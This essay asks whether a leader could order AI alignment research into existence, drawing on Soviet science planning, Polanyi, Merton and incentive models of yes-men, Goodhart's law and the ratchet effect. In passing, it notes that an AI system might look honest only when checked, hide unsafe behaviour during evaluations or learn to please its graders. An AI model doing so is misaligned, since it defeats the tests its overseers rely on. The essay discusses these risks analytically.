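# Whether safety research can be produced by command

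## The question, and the dispute over planned science

In command research, a superior authority that the researchers cannot refuse sets the topics, deadlines and rewards. The Soviet Union tried to run most of its science this way, and the Chinese and American governments have ordered particular results, including a malaria drug and a submarine reactor. A newer question is whether this method could make artificial intelligence safe. Suppose a leader with no rivals, at home or abroad, orders a national institute to solve AI alignment (roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) within five years. In the fifth year, the institute delivers a long report and a table of good scores. The leader, who both ordered the research and judges its results, now has to decide whether to believe the report.

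There are decent reasons to expect a ruler's command to produce real safety research. AI companies race each other, so a company that stops for a year to find out whether its model is safe falls behind its competitors. A ruler without competitors loses nothing by waiting. The ruler can also move the ablest people in the country onto the problem, give them more computing power than any university could buy, and extend the deadline if the work turns out harder than expected.

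The doubts start from the same monopoly. Competitors push people into haste, but they also gain by showing that somebody else's claim is false, and a leader without competitors has no rivals to do this. The leader must rely on a technical report by people whose posts depend on pleasing a reader who cannot follow the argument. An outside critic who could examine a result and dispute it in public, and whose career did not depend on the leader, would help, but it is not obvious where the leader in the example would find one.

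This hardly matters for some orders, because their outcomes can soon be checked. A superior can see whether a bomb exploded without knowing any physics, or whether a patient recovered without knowing any medicine. Alignment has few outcomes of that kind.

### Why alignment claims are hard to check

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers intend, and on finding out whether they do. Finding out is hard because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well. Developers then know how the system behaved in training, but much less about what it will do in situations that training didn't include. A system that has learned to be honest can earn the same score as one that has learned to look honest when someone is likely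 to check. Researchers look for training methods that produce honest systems, and for ways to distinguish the two kinds by testing a system or inspecting its inner workings.

Most AI research shows that a system can do something, but an alignment claim needs evidence that a dangerous behaviour will not occur, even when someone tries to provoke it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an evidence-of-absence problem.

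One success is enough to show that a system can solve a certain problem, but a run of clean tests can only support an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For a thousand clean trials, that bound is three failures in a thousand. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

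Even that arithmetic is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. Navaie gives reasons to doubt each assumption: hostile users look for inputs that no tester tried, conditions change after release, and an advanced system may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, in which case a pass could itself be a sign that something is wrong. Aviation, which also has to show an absence of catastrophic failures, aims for fewer than one per billion flight hours. Navaie offers this figure as an analogy and not as a target, because aviation has accident records and well-defined ways for an aircraft to fail, and alignment has neither. Testers also cannot push a system until it fails if the failure might kill them.

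Some alignment results don't have this difficulty. If a researcher claims that a particular model lies under particular conditions, a colleague with access to the model can run it and see. Bad news can often be checked this way, but a leader who orders good news is asking for results that mostly can't be.

### Funding, topics and criticism

Central funding, central choice of topics, and the absence of criticism often occur together, but a government can have one without the others, and they do different kinds of damage. People arguing about state science tend to conflate them.

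The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa is a useful example of a scientist with an imposed topic. He returned to the Soviet Union in 1934 after more than a decade at Cambridge and wanted to move into biophysics, to study the mechanics of muscle. According to *Ideology and practice of planning fundamental research in the USSR (1920–1930)* (Vaganov, 2024), the Communist Party's Politburo and the government in effect told him to stay with strong magnetic fields and low temperatures. His low-temperature work later won a Nobel prize. The order overrode his wishes, but other physicists could still judge the physics. It also helped that he already excelled in the imposed field.

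Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected the science of heredity as geneticists understood it, gained influence with the political leadership. The Society for Freedom in Science (1953), an association British scientists founded to resist the planning of research, described two conferences, the earlier in 1939, after which the state eliminated genetics throughout the country. The Society took the affair as proof that central control debases science. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that dictating scientists' conclusions debases science, since geneticists could have survived an order to work on wheat but not a rule that Lysenko was right about it.

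### The case for planning

Nikolai Bukharin, a leading theorist of the Soviet Communist Party, wrote in 1927 that a planned economy in science would inevitably bring "an increasingly rapid growth in the productivity of scientific labour" (Vaganov's translation). The planners reasoned by analogy with industry. If the state planned production, and science served production, then the state had to plan science as well, and a plan would stop institutes from duplicating each other's work or wasting effort on trivial topics. In 1931 Bukharin organised a national conference in Moscow on the planning of research and told it to put practice first. He was not persuaded by the usual objection that pure science follows its own logic. Fehér's *Science and Liberalism* reports that in 1935 he told the chemist Michael Polanyi that the division between pure and applied science was a product of capitalism,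 which had deprived scientists of any awareness of their social function.

Vaganov judges that the predicted growth did not come, though the evidence for this is uneven. Part of it is a calculation that capital productivity fell more sharply in the 1930s than at any other time in the country's history, but this measures the whole economy and relates only loosely to laboratories. A letter that Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in March 1945 is more relevant, because Kapitsa could name only one major Soviet contribution to technology in the 27 years since the revolution, synthetic rubber. But Soviet physicists and chemists also did research that won Nobel prizes. Vaganov explains that scientists complied with the plan outwardly and carried on with whatever interested them. If so, the Soviet record is weak evidence for or against Bukharin's prediction, because much of the best work was planned only in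 name.

Bukharin also led the Soviet delegation to a 1931 congress on the history of science in London. The delegation made a deep impression on J. D. Bernal, an Irish-born crystallographer and communist, who went on to make the fullest case for planning in *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1939). In *JD Bernal*, a sympathetic portrait, Sheehan (2021) identifies the book's main theme as the frustration of science under capitalism, which Bernal thought only a socialist order could end. His complaint was partly moral. In a 1938 essay with the same title as his book, he argued that hunger and much disease persisted although there was no longer any technical obstacle to ending them, and that to starve useful research of money was "but one step removed from the starving of man".

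The planners also had a practical complaint, and this part of their case has held up well. In Martyn Hammersley's fair summary, *Selling science short* (Times Higher Education, 1995), they argued that science wasted effort and had outgrown its old forms of organisation, and that some branches of physics had become so expensive that only states could pay for them. They wanted people with a wide knowledge of science to set the priorities and properly balance basic and applied work, but they accepted that nobody could run science as a branch of the civil service. Pielke (2014), in *In Retrospect*, credits Bernal with the first estimates of what whole governments spent on research, and observes that his demand for socially useful science has since become common ground, even among conservative American senators.

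Bernal did not ask for research by command. His 1938 essay argued that scientists collaborate because they see that they need each other, not because a superior authority forces them: "Not orders, but advice, determine action." He kept that passage in his 1939 book. Yet the same book, as Pielke notes, held up the Soviet Union as the one state where science was fulfilling its proper function, even though orders determined a good deal there. Bernal's scheme also did not explain what happens when planners reject the advice. The conflict over Lysenko put the scheme to the test. Bernal was committed to genetics, but, as Sheehan concedes, he described the conflict as a difference of emphasis between heredity and environment, and equivocated when it became a scandal.

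### Polanyi's reply

Polanyi, a Hungarian-born professor at Manchester, attacked Bernal's book the year it appeared and refined his argument over the next two decades. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) presents the mature version. It begins by observing that scientists who choose their own problems are already coordinated, because each takes new problems from what the others have just published. Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment. If each scientist were isolated in a separate room, research would soon stop, whereas a group of women shelling peas would shell the same total in separate rooms as they would together.

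Polanyi illustrated this with a very large jigsaw puzzle that several helpers have to finish quickly. If the pieces are divided among them and each helper works alone, they get almost nowhere, since few of the pieces in any one lot fit together. If they work in sight of each other, each piece one helper places opens a next step, which is taken by whoever holds the right piece. Nobody knows the finished picture, so nobody can assign the steps in advance. A director who tried would limit the joint effort to what one person can see, and would "paralyse their cooperation". Polanyi drew a sweeping conclusion about science from this: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

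Polanyi held that public money does no harm as long as scientific opinion guides where it goes, so the argument is not about who pays. By scientific opinion he meant the overlapping judgements of specialists, each of whom can assess work in neighbouring fields. Scientists exercise this authority over one another rather than answering to someone above them. The Society for Freedom in Science, which Polanyi helped to set up to oppose planning, also granted that controlled teamwork was essential for some problems.

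Fehér objects that the jigsaw comparison shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, and that to show it is harmful Polanyi needed a different comparison, between science and a growing organism. The history in the essay has a similar weakness. In 1945 British officials asked the Royal Society, the national academy, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. The lists were vague, and the recommendation for a strong school of analytical chemistry never reached Polanyi, who held the chair of physical chemistry at Manchester. The episode illustrates how ineffective committees can be, but it is weak evidence about a ruler who can command, because the Royal Society could only recommend.

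Another of Polanyi's examples supports both sides of the dispute. On a BBC programme in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell could not think of a technical use for the theory of relativity. The atomic bomb provided one a few months later. Polanyi took this to show that nobody can steer research towards benefits that nobody can foresee, which is surely right about Einstein in 1905. But the bomb itself was built on a government's orders. Polanyi allowed for such cases by excluding government and industrial laboratories from his argument and accepting that scientists willingly turn to public tasks in emergencies. As Fehér reads his wider writings, Polanyi thought direction does no harm in applied science, where the goal comes from outside anyway. Hartl takes Polanyi's warnings seriously in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (2012), but also thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

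Alignment does not fit neatly into this division between pure and applied science. As in applied science, its goal comes from outside, because somebody wants a safe system. But it has no settled principles to apply, and an institute ordered to solve it would have to make discoveries that its planners cannot list beforehand. By Polanyi's reasoning, a leader could reasonably choose the goal but would be unwise to choose the steps. A secret institute would also fail to meet the condition in Polanyi's jigsaw analogy that the helpers can see each other's pieces.

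### Organised scepticism

Polanyi worried mostly about who picks the next problem. The leader in the example also worries about whether the answer is true, and the American sociologist Robert K. Merton is more help with that. Merton wrote *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) during the Second World War and, as Schendzielorz and Reinhart (2021) point out in *Democratic and Scientific Ethos*, with the rise of fascism and totalitarianism in view. In it he set out four norms that scientists hold each other to. They judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. They treat findings as common property, which makes secrecy a breach. They are supposed to be disinterested. And they practise organised scepticism, the detached scrutiny of every belief by the standards of logic and evidence. Merton calls this last norm "both a methodological and an institutional mandate". The institutional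 part matters most for command research, because a community that makes doubt part of everyone's job does not have to rely on one brave person to speak up.

Merton thought that undemocratic societies could do science too. Louis XIV and Peter the Great both founded academies. He thought the better question was how much of its scientific potential a society turns into achievement. The later history of Soviet physics fits this view. *Freedom and physics* (Physics Today, 2014) counts eight Nobel-winning physicists who trained and did their prize-winning work in the Soviet Union. It also quotes the physicist Andre Geim, who took a doctorate there in 1987, as saying that by then the surest way for an experimenter to reach the top was to confirm the theory of an eminent Soviet theoretician. Those experimenters had money and training, but they no longer had a reason to prove an important person wrong.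 An alignment institute whose researchers lost that reason would produce mostly confirmations.

### Four questions for every case

The dispute was never settled, partly because both sides argued about science in general. Particular programmes are easier to judge, and four questions distinguish them.

1. Could anyone check the outcome? Where a bomb had to explode, the superior needed no expertise and the researchers could not bluff for long.
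2. Who could contradict the researchers? The answer may be a foreign laboratory, a rival institute or a regulator, and sometimes it is nobody.
3. What did failure cost them? Fear of punishment can make people work harder at the problem. It can also make them work harder at the report, and which of these happens probably depends on how easily someone can check the outcome.
4. Did the findings reach those who could act on them? Bernal's scientists were to govern by advice, and advice does nothing in a locked drawer. A programme can discover exactly what is wrong with a machine and still leave its operators in the dark.

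## Why researchers report what their superiors want to hear

A superior who cannot check a result still has to decide which researchers to promote, and the obvious way is to compare their reports with the superior's own opinion. The closer a report is to that opinion, the more competent the researcher looks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models this problem with employers who want to hear the truth. The workers conform anyway, because the employers judge their work subjectively and need some way to make them try hard.

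The argument starts from a question whose true answer nobody will ever learn for certain. A researcher on a fixed salary has no reason to lie about the answer, but little reason to work hard to find it. The superior therefore ties pay to performance, and can judge a report only by comparing it with their own rough opinion. This partly works, because careful findings and rough opinions both track the truth, so careful findings tend to be closer to the superior's opinion than sloppy ones. But it also rewards researchers for finding out what the superior thinks and shading their reports towards it.

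### A worked example

Suppose the question has a numerical answer and nobody has any reason beforehand to favour one value over another (a flat prior). The researcher's finding equals the truth plus a random error with a variance (average squared size) of 1. The superior's opinion is less accurate, with an error variance of 4. The researcher hears this opinion second-hand, which adds another error with a variance of 1. The three errors are independent, so as evidence about the truth, the overheard opinion has an error variance of 4 + 1 = 5.

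An honest researcher uses both pieces of evidence, because even a crude opinion contains some information. The best estimate weights each piece in inverse proportion to its error variance. The variance is 1 for the finding and 5 for the overheard opinion, so the finding gets 5/6 of the weight and the opinion gets 1/6. The estimate's error variance is then (5/6)² × 1 + (1/6)² × 5, or about 0.83.

A researcher whose pay depends on matching the superior's opinion will instead minimize the average squared gap between the report and that actual opinion. If the finding gets weight *w* and the overheard opinion gets 1 − *w*, the gap is 5*w*² + (1 − *w*)². The 5 is the combined variance of the researcher's error and the superior's, and the second term comes from mishearing. The gap is smallest when the finding gets 1/6 of the weight and the overheard opinion gets 5/6, the reverse of the earlier weights.

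| Report | Weight on the finding | Weight on the overheard opinion | Average squared error against the truth | Average squared gap from the superior's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| Best match to the superior | 1/6 | 5/6 | 3.5 | 0.83 |

The superior began with an opinion whose error variance was 4, and the report is hardly more accurate. Worse, the report agrees closely with that opinion, so the superior could easily take it as confirmation.

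A superior who knew the weights could try to undo the shading by subtracting 5/6 of their opinion from the report and multiplying the remainder by six. This recovers the finding but multiplies the mishearing error by five, so the recovered finding has an error variance of 1 + 25 = 26. Combining it with the superior's opinion reduces the error variance from 4 to about 3.5, whereas an honest report would have reduced it to about 0.83, so most of the benefit of the research is lost. It makes sense that conformity leads to more centralised decisions in Prendergast's paper, since there is little point in delegating to people who repeat your own view.

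The exact reversal results from the particular numbers chosen. If the mishearing error has variance *n*, the report that best matches the superior's opinion puts a weight of *n*/(*n* + 5) on the finding. If the superior keeps quiet, *n* is very large and the report is close to the plain finding. If the superior announces an opinion, *n* is zero and the researcher can match that opinion perfectly without doing any research.

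*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises a good objection to the model. If the model fully explained yes-men, their bosses would hide their opinions until the last possible moment, but real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they do so to display dominance, or because their own bosses will think badly of a manager whose staff disagree with him. A state's leader has no boss, but every minister and institute director between the leader and the laboratory does. A leader who has publicly promised to solve alignment within five years has also already made the expected answer clear to everyone.

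### What an independent test changes

Suppose instead that pay depends on how close the report comes to a later test of the truth, and that the test has its own error, with variance *v*, unrelated to anyone else's. The average squared gap between report and test is the report's average squared error plus *v*. The researcher can't change *v*, so the best policy is to make the report as accurate as possible, and the weights return to 5/6 and 1/6.

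This result holds however noisy the test is, as long as its error is independent of the superior's. A bomb test meets this condition because whether the bomb explodes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a fraction *c* of the superior's error carries over into the test, the best weight on the finding falls to (5 − 4*c*)/6. At *c* = 1/2, the researcher weights the finding and the opinion equally, and the error variance against the truth rises to 1.5. Test designers who share the superior's assumptions, or who work in the superior's office, could easily introduce this kind of shared error.

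Some economists regard the market as the independent test. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argued from a libertarian position that yes-men are found mainly in government, because a firm whose staff flatter their superiors loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a ministry keeps operating. He is right that a command programme lacks this feedback. But the market corrects only the errors that show up in sales, and a company could sell an unsafe AI system profitably for years before anyone discovered the flaw.

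### Effort follows the measure

The yes-men model has one question and one report, but an alignment institute has several jobs at once, including raising scores on safety tests and looking for dangers that no test covers. A leader can read the scores, but it is hard to credit researchers for a search that found nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others, using the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills much better than they measure curiosity or creative thinking. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the test answers to improve her rating. But critics of incentive pay worried more about honest teachers, who would respond to the bonus by drilling basic skills and dropping the rest.

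Suppose the employer can measure effort on one task exactly but can't measure effort on another. Let *B*₁ be the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, *B*₂ the value of an extra unit on the unmeasured one, and *d* the units of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The best reward per unit of measured effort is then *B*₁ − *dB*₂, the value of the work gained minus the value of the work lost. If *d* is a half and the unmeasured work is worth three times as much per unit, the best reward is negative, and the employer should pay people to do less of the measured task.

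Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a job in which the unmeasured task is indispensable and the worker finds effort on either task equally tiring. The best contract is a fixed wage, because any bonus for the measured task, however small, leads the worker to put all their effort into it and leaves the employer with nothing of value. This result assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and will do some of it without a bonus, which is probably truer of scientists than of most workers. When an employer can separate the tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable ones to one person, with strong incentives, and the unmeasurable ones to another, with weak incentives. An institute could pay one group for its scores and put another on a plain salary to look for trouble, as long as the second group didn't need the first group's goodwill to do its work.

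### When a good measure goes bad

A score can also be an excellent guide until people are paid according to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity in past statistics tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes", which became known as Goodhart's law. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been genuine. It depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and people behave differently once the measure affects their pay.

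The score can be written as *M* = *G* + *N*, where *G* is real safety and *N* is everything else that affects the score. If *G* and *N* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a system that scores 10 has an expected safety of 5, because on average half of the score comes from *N*. If researchers then train the system on the test questions and add 10 to *N*, the score rises by 10 but safety doesn't change. This is target gaming, which means raising the measured quantity without achieving what it was meant to represent.

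*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. Choosing the top scorer among many candidates also selects for luck, as in the example above. A score may stop tracking quality when it is pushed to levels nobody has seen before. Acting on the score directly may do nothing for the quality that used to produce high scores. And people with a stake in the result may look for ways to inflate it, as may AI systems that learn to please their graders. Only this last failure requires bad faith, so removing cheats would not prevent the other three, which could occur even in an institute where everyone is honest.

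### Success that raises the next target

Planning can also give people a reason to hide success. A plan target is a quantity that a subordinate is ordered to reach in a set period and rewarded for reaching. Planners usually base next year's target partly on this year's result, a practice economists call the ratchet principle. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models how an enterprise weighs a bonus now against harder targets later.

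In a simple version, the enterprise earns a bonus *b* for each unit above the target, and the planner raises the next target by a fraction *λ* of the excess. An extra unit this year earns *b* immediately, but it also raises next year's target by *λ* and later targets by steadily smaller amounts, which reduces the enterprise's future bonuses. If the enterprise discounts future income at an annual rate *r*, the extra unit is worth only *br*/(*r* + *λ*). With *r* at 10% and *λ* at 40%, this reduces the incentive by four-fifths.

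Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that a firm generally knows more than the central planner about what it can produce. A good year reveals some of what the firm would rather keep to itself, which gives the planner a reason to raise the next target. A laboratory has the same motive to hold back a finding for a lean year, and such reserves were a familiar form of gaming in Soviet planning. Together with the pressure to please, the ratchet effect should produce reports of steady success, only slightly above the plan.

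Competition between employers considerably weakens the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without such competition. The effects almost vanished when employers had to compete, and it made little difference whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. The experiment's conditions differ from those of a national institute, but command research by definition lacks this competition, since the researchers can't refuse the order and work elsewhere.

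### Remedies and what they assume

Prendergast's remedy is to give up incentive pay. A researcher on a flat salary loses nothing by reporting the best estimate, and the example suggests that this honesty can outweigh a large drop in effort. Even if the researcher worked so much less that the finding's error variance tripled, an honest report would have an error variance of about 1.9, well below the 3.5 for a hard-working researcher who reports what the superior wants to hear.

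The superior also has to stop rewarding agreement in every other way, which is harder than abolishing a bonus because promotions, equipment and access to the leader can all replace it. Bureaucratic rules help somewhat. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) argues that firms with biased supervisors will make pay less sensitive to performance and hand out rewards by fixed procedure, even though the procedure sometimes rewards the wrong person. A salary also doesn't remove the wish to look clever. *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu) describes subordinates who defy an instruction because defiance suggests that they have good information of their own. A leader with such subordinates would hear plenty of dissent but could not take it at face value.

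Commands can partly replace bonuses. According to *The Economics of Wild Goose Chases* (Prendergast, 2012), firms whose supervisors direct the work are less likely to offer formal incentives. But authority in that model depends on superiors knowing more than the workers about where the workers will be productive. A leader who cannot follow the technical argument knows less about this than the researchers do.

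Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), however, show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an employer can secure both effort and honesty with what they call an integrity contract. In the worked example, the superior asks for two numbers, what the researcher found and what the researcher heard of the superior's opinion. The superior combines them with weights of 1/6 and 5/6, respectively, and pays according to how well the result predicts that opinion. Honest answers give the best prediction, so the researcher gains nothing by lying. A better finding still earns more, and the superior can read it separately. But the contract works only if the superior knows all the error variances and the researcher believes that an unwelcome finding will have no consequences beyond the contract.

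A leader could instead set two teams to work on the same problem and pay each for agreeing with the other. If each team knows only its own finding, each does best by reporting it. This stops working once the leader has published an opinion. Suppose the second team puts weight *w* on its own finding and the rest on the leader's opinion. The first team then comes closest to the second by putting only 4*w*/5 on its own finding, which gives the second team a reason to lower its weight too. The only stable weight is zero, at which both teams repeat the leader's opinion. Rival teams therefore need separate sources of error and no common hint about the expected answer. They may also need to be kept apart, which conflicts with Polanyi's advice that helpers on a jigsaw puzzle should see each other's pieces. Paying a team to prove the other wrong removes the incentive to agree, but then somebody has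 to judge the dispute. If the leader is the judge, both teams will again try to guess the leader's opinion.

The remaining remedy is to reward bad news. In Levitt and Snyder (1997), *Is no news bad news?*, a worker privately learns how likely a project is to succeed, and the employer wants to hear early if the chances are poor. The best contract pays most for success, least for a failure that comes without warning, and something in between for a warning. Suppose success pays 10, failure without warning pays 0, and a warning pays 4 and leads the employer to cancel the project. A worker who puts the chance of success below 40% then expects to earn more by giving the warning.

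Paying for warnings also softens the consequences of poor work, and once the employer has cancelled a project, nobody can find out whether it would have failed. Levitt and Snyder show that warnings cost the employer nothing extra if the employer never acts on them in a way that changes the outcome. Intervening weakens the link between effort and result, which makes it more expensive to get people to work hard. The employer therefore gains by promising in advance to let some projects continue even though they are expected to lose money. For example, if success brings in 20 and failure costs 20, any project with less than a 50% chance of success loses money on average, but an employer using the payments above would let projects with a 40% to 50% chance continue. An employer who cannot make such a promise credible may do best to stop asking for warnings.

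Both conditions are a problem for AI safety. The contract requires an outcome that everyone eventually sees, but the failure of an alignment method may stay hidden for years or show up as a catastrophe. The contract also requires a superior who will sometimes ignore a warning. That is a sensible business rule for a film or a new car, but a leader who promised to release an AI system that the researchers thought was probably dangerous would be reckless. A safety institute exists so that somebody will intervene when it reports a problem, and in this model intervention makes honest warnings expensive to obtain.

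### Loyal advisers and competent ones

All these remedies require a superior who wants the truth and appoints people able to find it. Rulers sometimes avoid appointing able advisers because such advisers are better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, and so know better when they would benefit from betrayal. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin make this argument in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

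Suppose an adviser of competence *c* produces work worth *v*(*c*) and betrays the ruler with probability *p*(*c*), both of which rise with *c*, and the ruler loses *L* if betrayed. The ruler's expected gain is *v*(*c*) − *Lp*(*c*), so the more the ruler stands to lose, the less competent the adviser he or she will choose. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists behind the original model called it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, adds the prospects that subordinates have elsewhere. Someone who would do badly under any other ruler has good reason to keep this one in power.

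Whether a leader without rivals can risk appointing clever advisers depends on how the leader became secure. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes overthrow less likely but raises the stakes for the ruler, who then cares more about loyalty and less about competence. The ruler makes bad decisions that better-informed subordinates have no chance to stop, and Egorov and Sonin give Mao's Great Leap Forward as an example. AI could sharpen the trade-off between loyalty and competence, because a scientist who knows how to make a powerful system obey the ruler may also know how to make it obey somebody else.

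## Soviet research institutes and the plan

The Soviet Union ran the largest trial of command research so far, planning the science of a whole country for about sixty years. Schneider (1994), in *Research and Development Management*, describes its research workforce in the second half of the twentieth century as one of the largest in the world, possibly the largest. Yet Schneider counts two of its most famous products, the hydrogen bomb and Sputnik, as exceptions in a system that seldom turned research into working technology.

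### Institutes and factories

The Academy of Sciences was responsible for basic research. The ministries, each of which ran a branch of industry such as shipbuilding or machine tools, had their own institutes for applied work, and universities did some of both. Gosplan, the state planning committee, was above them all, as was a State Committee for Science and Technology from 1965. According to Schroeder (1989), in *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*, the central agencies had to forecast where technology was going, choose what to introduce, assign the research to institutes and the manufacturing to factories, and fix the prices and rewards.

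The institutes had little contact with the factories that were supposed to use their results. A ministry typically chose a manufacturer only after the designers had finished, so the engineers who would find out whether a design worked came in too late to influence it. *Organizing for Innovation in the 1970s* (Cocks, 1978) reports that a new machine typically needed 25 official approvals to get from institute to factory, and that a system of 10 to 15 machines could need 400 to 500. The American economist Joseph Berliner blamed part of the country's poor record in innovation on the separation between institutes and factories. Cocks paraphrases him as saying that no one's concern with the end result extended beyond their own stage of the work.

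### How planning reached basic science

The government began with applied research. In 1918 it set up a department to assign technical tasks to institutes and monitor whether they fulfilled them. According to Vaganov, an Academy commission approved the draft but asked the department to avoid "excessive interference in creative scientific work." A decree of January 1927 required research in general to follow the needs of the economy. But that December Mikhail Pokrovsky, a deputy education minister, complained to a party congress that major institutions, when asked for a plan, naively handed over half a page listing whatever they were working on. The Academy failed to produce a plan for the first five-year plan, and only in 1931 did it produce the first plan in its 200-year history.

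In April of that year the government held the national planning conference that Bukharin had organised. The Academy responded with a resolution that praised the conference's importance, asked for a new planning body under Gosplan and called for further conferences. Vaganov reads the resolution as an endorsement that committed the Academy to very little. Conferences followed on magnetism, colloid chemistry, the physics of metals and even archaeology.

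Each institute had to have a thematic plan, a structured list of research topics. The topics had to form a coherent system grouped around key problems and fit the Academy's general plan, and planners divided them among the institutes. The plan also had to anticipate new problems that would emerge during the work. An honest researcher would have found this last requirement the hardest, because such problems are usually discovered by doing the research.

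Vladimir Vernadsky, a geochemist and member of the Academy, wrote in his diary in 1935 that planning usually ignored individuals and their deepest interests. That November Kapitsa lectured to professors and described them to his wife as inert, hungry and "so exhausted by hackwork." It is hard to tell how much of this the plan caused, because scientists were also poor, and by 1938 Vernadsky was recording constant arrests.

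### How factories met their targets

In the best-known story about Soviet planning, a factory meets its target for tonnes of nails by making one giant nail. The story comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, and it is evidence of what readers found funny rather than of what any factory did. The same goes for the saying "Nobody works, and yet the plan gets fulfilled", which Schneider quotes as the view of the man in the street. The documented cases are less neat, but they show who knew about the deception and why they kept quiet.

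Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers and officials who had emigrated. He found that a director who missed the monthly output target by one percentage point typically lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. His respondents said that managers often "borrowed" output from the following month but rarely risked inventing a figure outright. Other interviewers heard similar accounts, and Western specialists concluded that small deceptions were common but large ones were rare.

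Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, tested this view against the records of the courts and the Communist Party's investigators, and found large frauds as well. He analysed 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 and 88 cases that party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Where the records allow an estimate, the false reports covered an average shortfall of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. These figures show that a manager could hide a large gap for months, but not how common such frauds were, because serious cases were probably more likely to reach the files.

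A tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its August plan, which it didn't complete until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to produce. The provincial party, whose own reputation depended on the region's results, told the director to make up the shortfall by 5 October instead of exposing it. On 2 October the factory reported that it had reached 100.3% of the September target, which it didn't reach until 15 October. Then the minister congratulated the factory on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew that they hadn't earned it and began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came out.

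The Ryazan meat scandal was a fraud of the same kind on a much larger scale. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to match American meat consumption by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party secretary of Ryazan province, promised very large increases, and Khrushchev endorsed the promises in public. Reported output grew very quickly for a while. Farms slaughtered their stock, including horses, and officials counted future deliveries as present ones and counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces. The meat did not appear in the shops. Larionov shot himself in January 1961, when the scandal became public.

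"Everyone is checking up all the time," a former ministry official told two Western researchers. The official was probably right, but most of the checkers had a stake in what they found, so very little of the checking was independent. A factory's customers might tolerate a late delivery to keep its goodwill, and its superiors needed good figures for their own reports. Harrison notes that whistle-blowers could expect retaliation, and that they usually complained about people much closer to them than the authorities in Moscow. People could still count tanks, and in 1960 the residents of new flats in Chelyabinsk could see that officials had accepted some of the buildings without roofs, but there was much less for them to see in research.

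### How institutes met theirs

Schroeder describes what went wrong with each of several measures of research that the authorities tried. Bonuses in research organisations depended on fulfilling the budget rather than finishing projects, which encouraged institutes to run many projects. Design offices often paid staff by the number of designs and got trivial, low-quality ones. Counting completed topics, which a thematic plan makes easy, would reward an institute for choosing small, safe topics.

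A more sensible measure was the "economic effect" of a result, meaning the money it would save the economy. In its simplest form, this is the saving per unit multiplied by the number of units. If an institute improves a motor, claims a saving of 10 roubles on each one and assumes that factories will make 100,000 of them, it can report an effect of a million roubles. If only one factory adopts the design and makes 2,000 motors, the true effect is 20,000 roubles, but by then the institute may have collected its reward. An institute can therefore describe its motor accurately and still overstate the effect by being too optimistic about how many factories will adopt it.

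Soviet investigators knew that these calculations of savings were poor. *R&D Contracts in the Soviet Union* (Martens, 1984) cites a 1933 review of 984 calculations, which found that only 36 were thorough and more than 300 simply asserted a saving. Even between 1957 and 1967, officials estimated savings for little more than half of the inventions and improvements that enterprises put to use.

The state also issued inventors' certificates, which gave inventors no exclusive right to their inventions but entitled them to a single payment for each, based on its estimated effect and capped at a low level. Inventors therefore had a reason to exaggerate the estimate, and the cap would have made several modest inventions more attractive than one important one. Martens quotes a Soviet writer's finding that only 2% of inventions from Academy and university institutes saved more than 100,000 roubles.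 Factory managers under pressure to introduce new products made minor changes to old ones, called them new and charged more.

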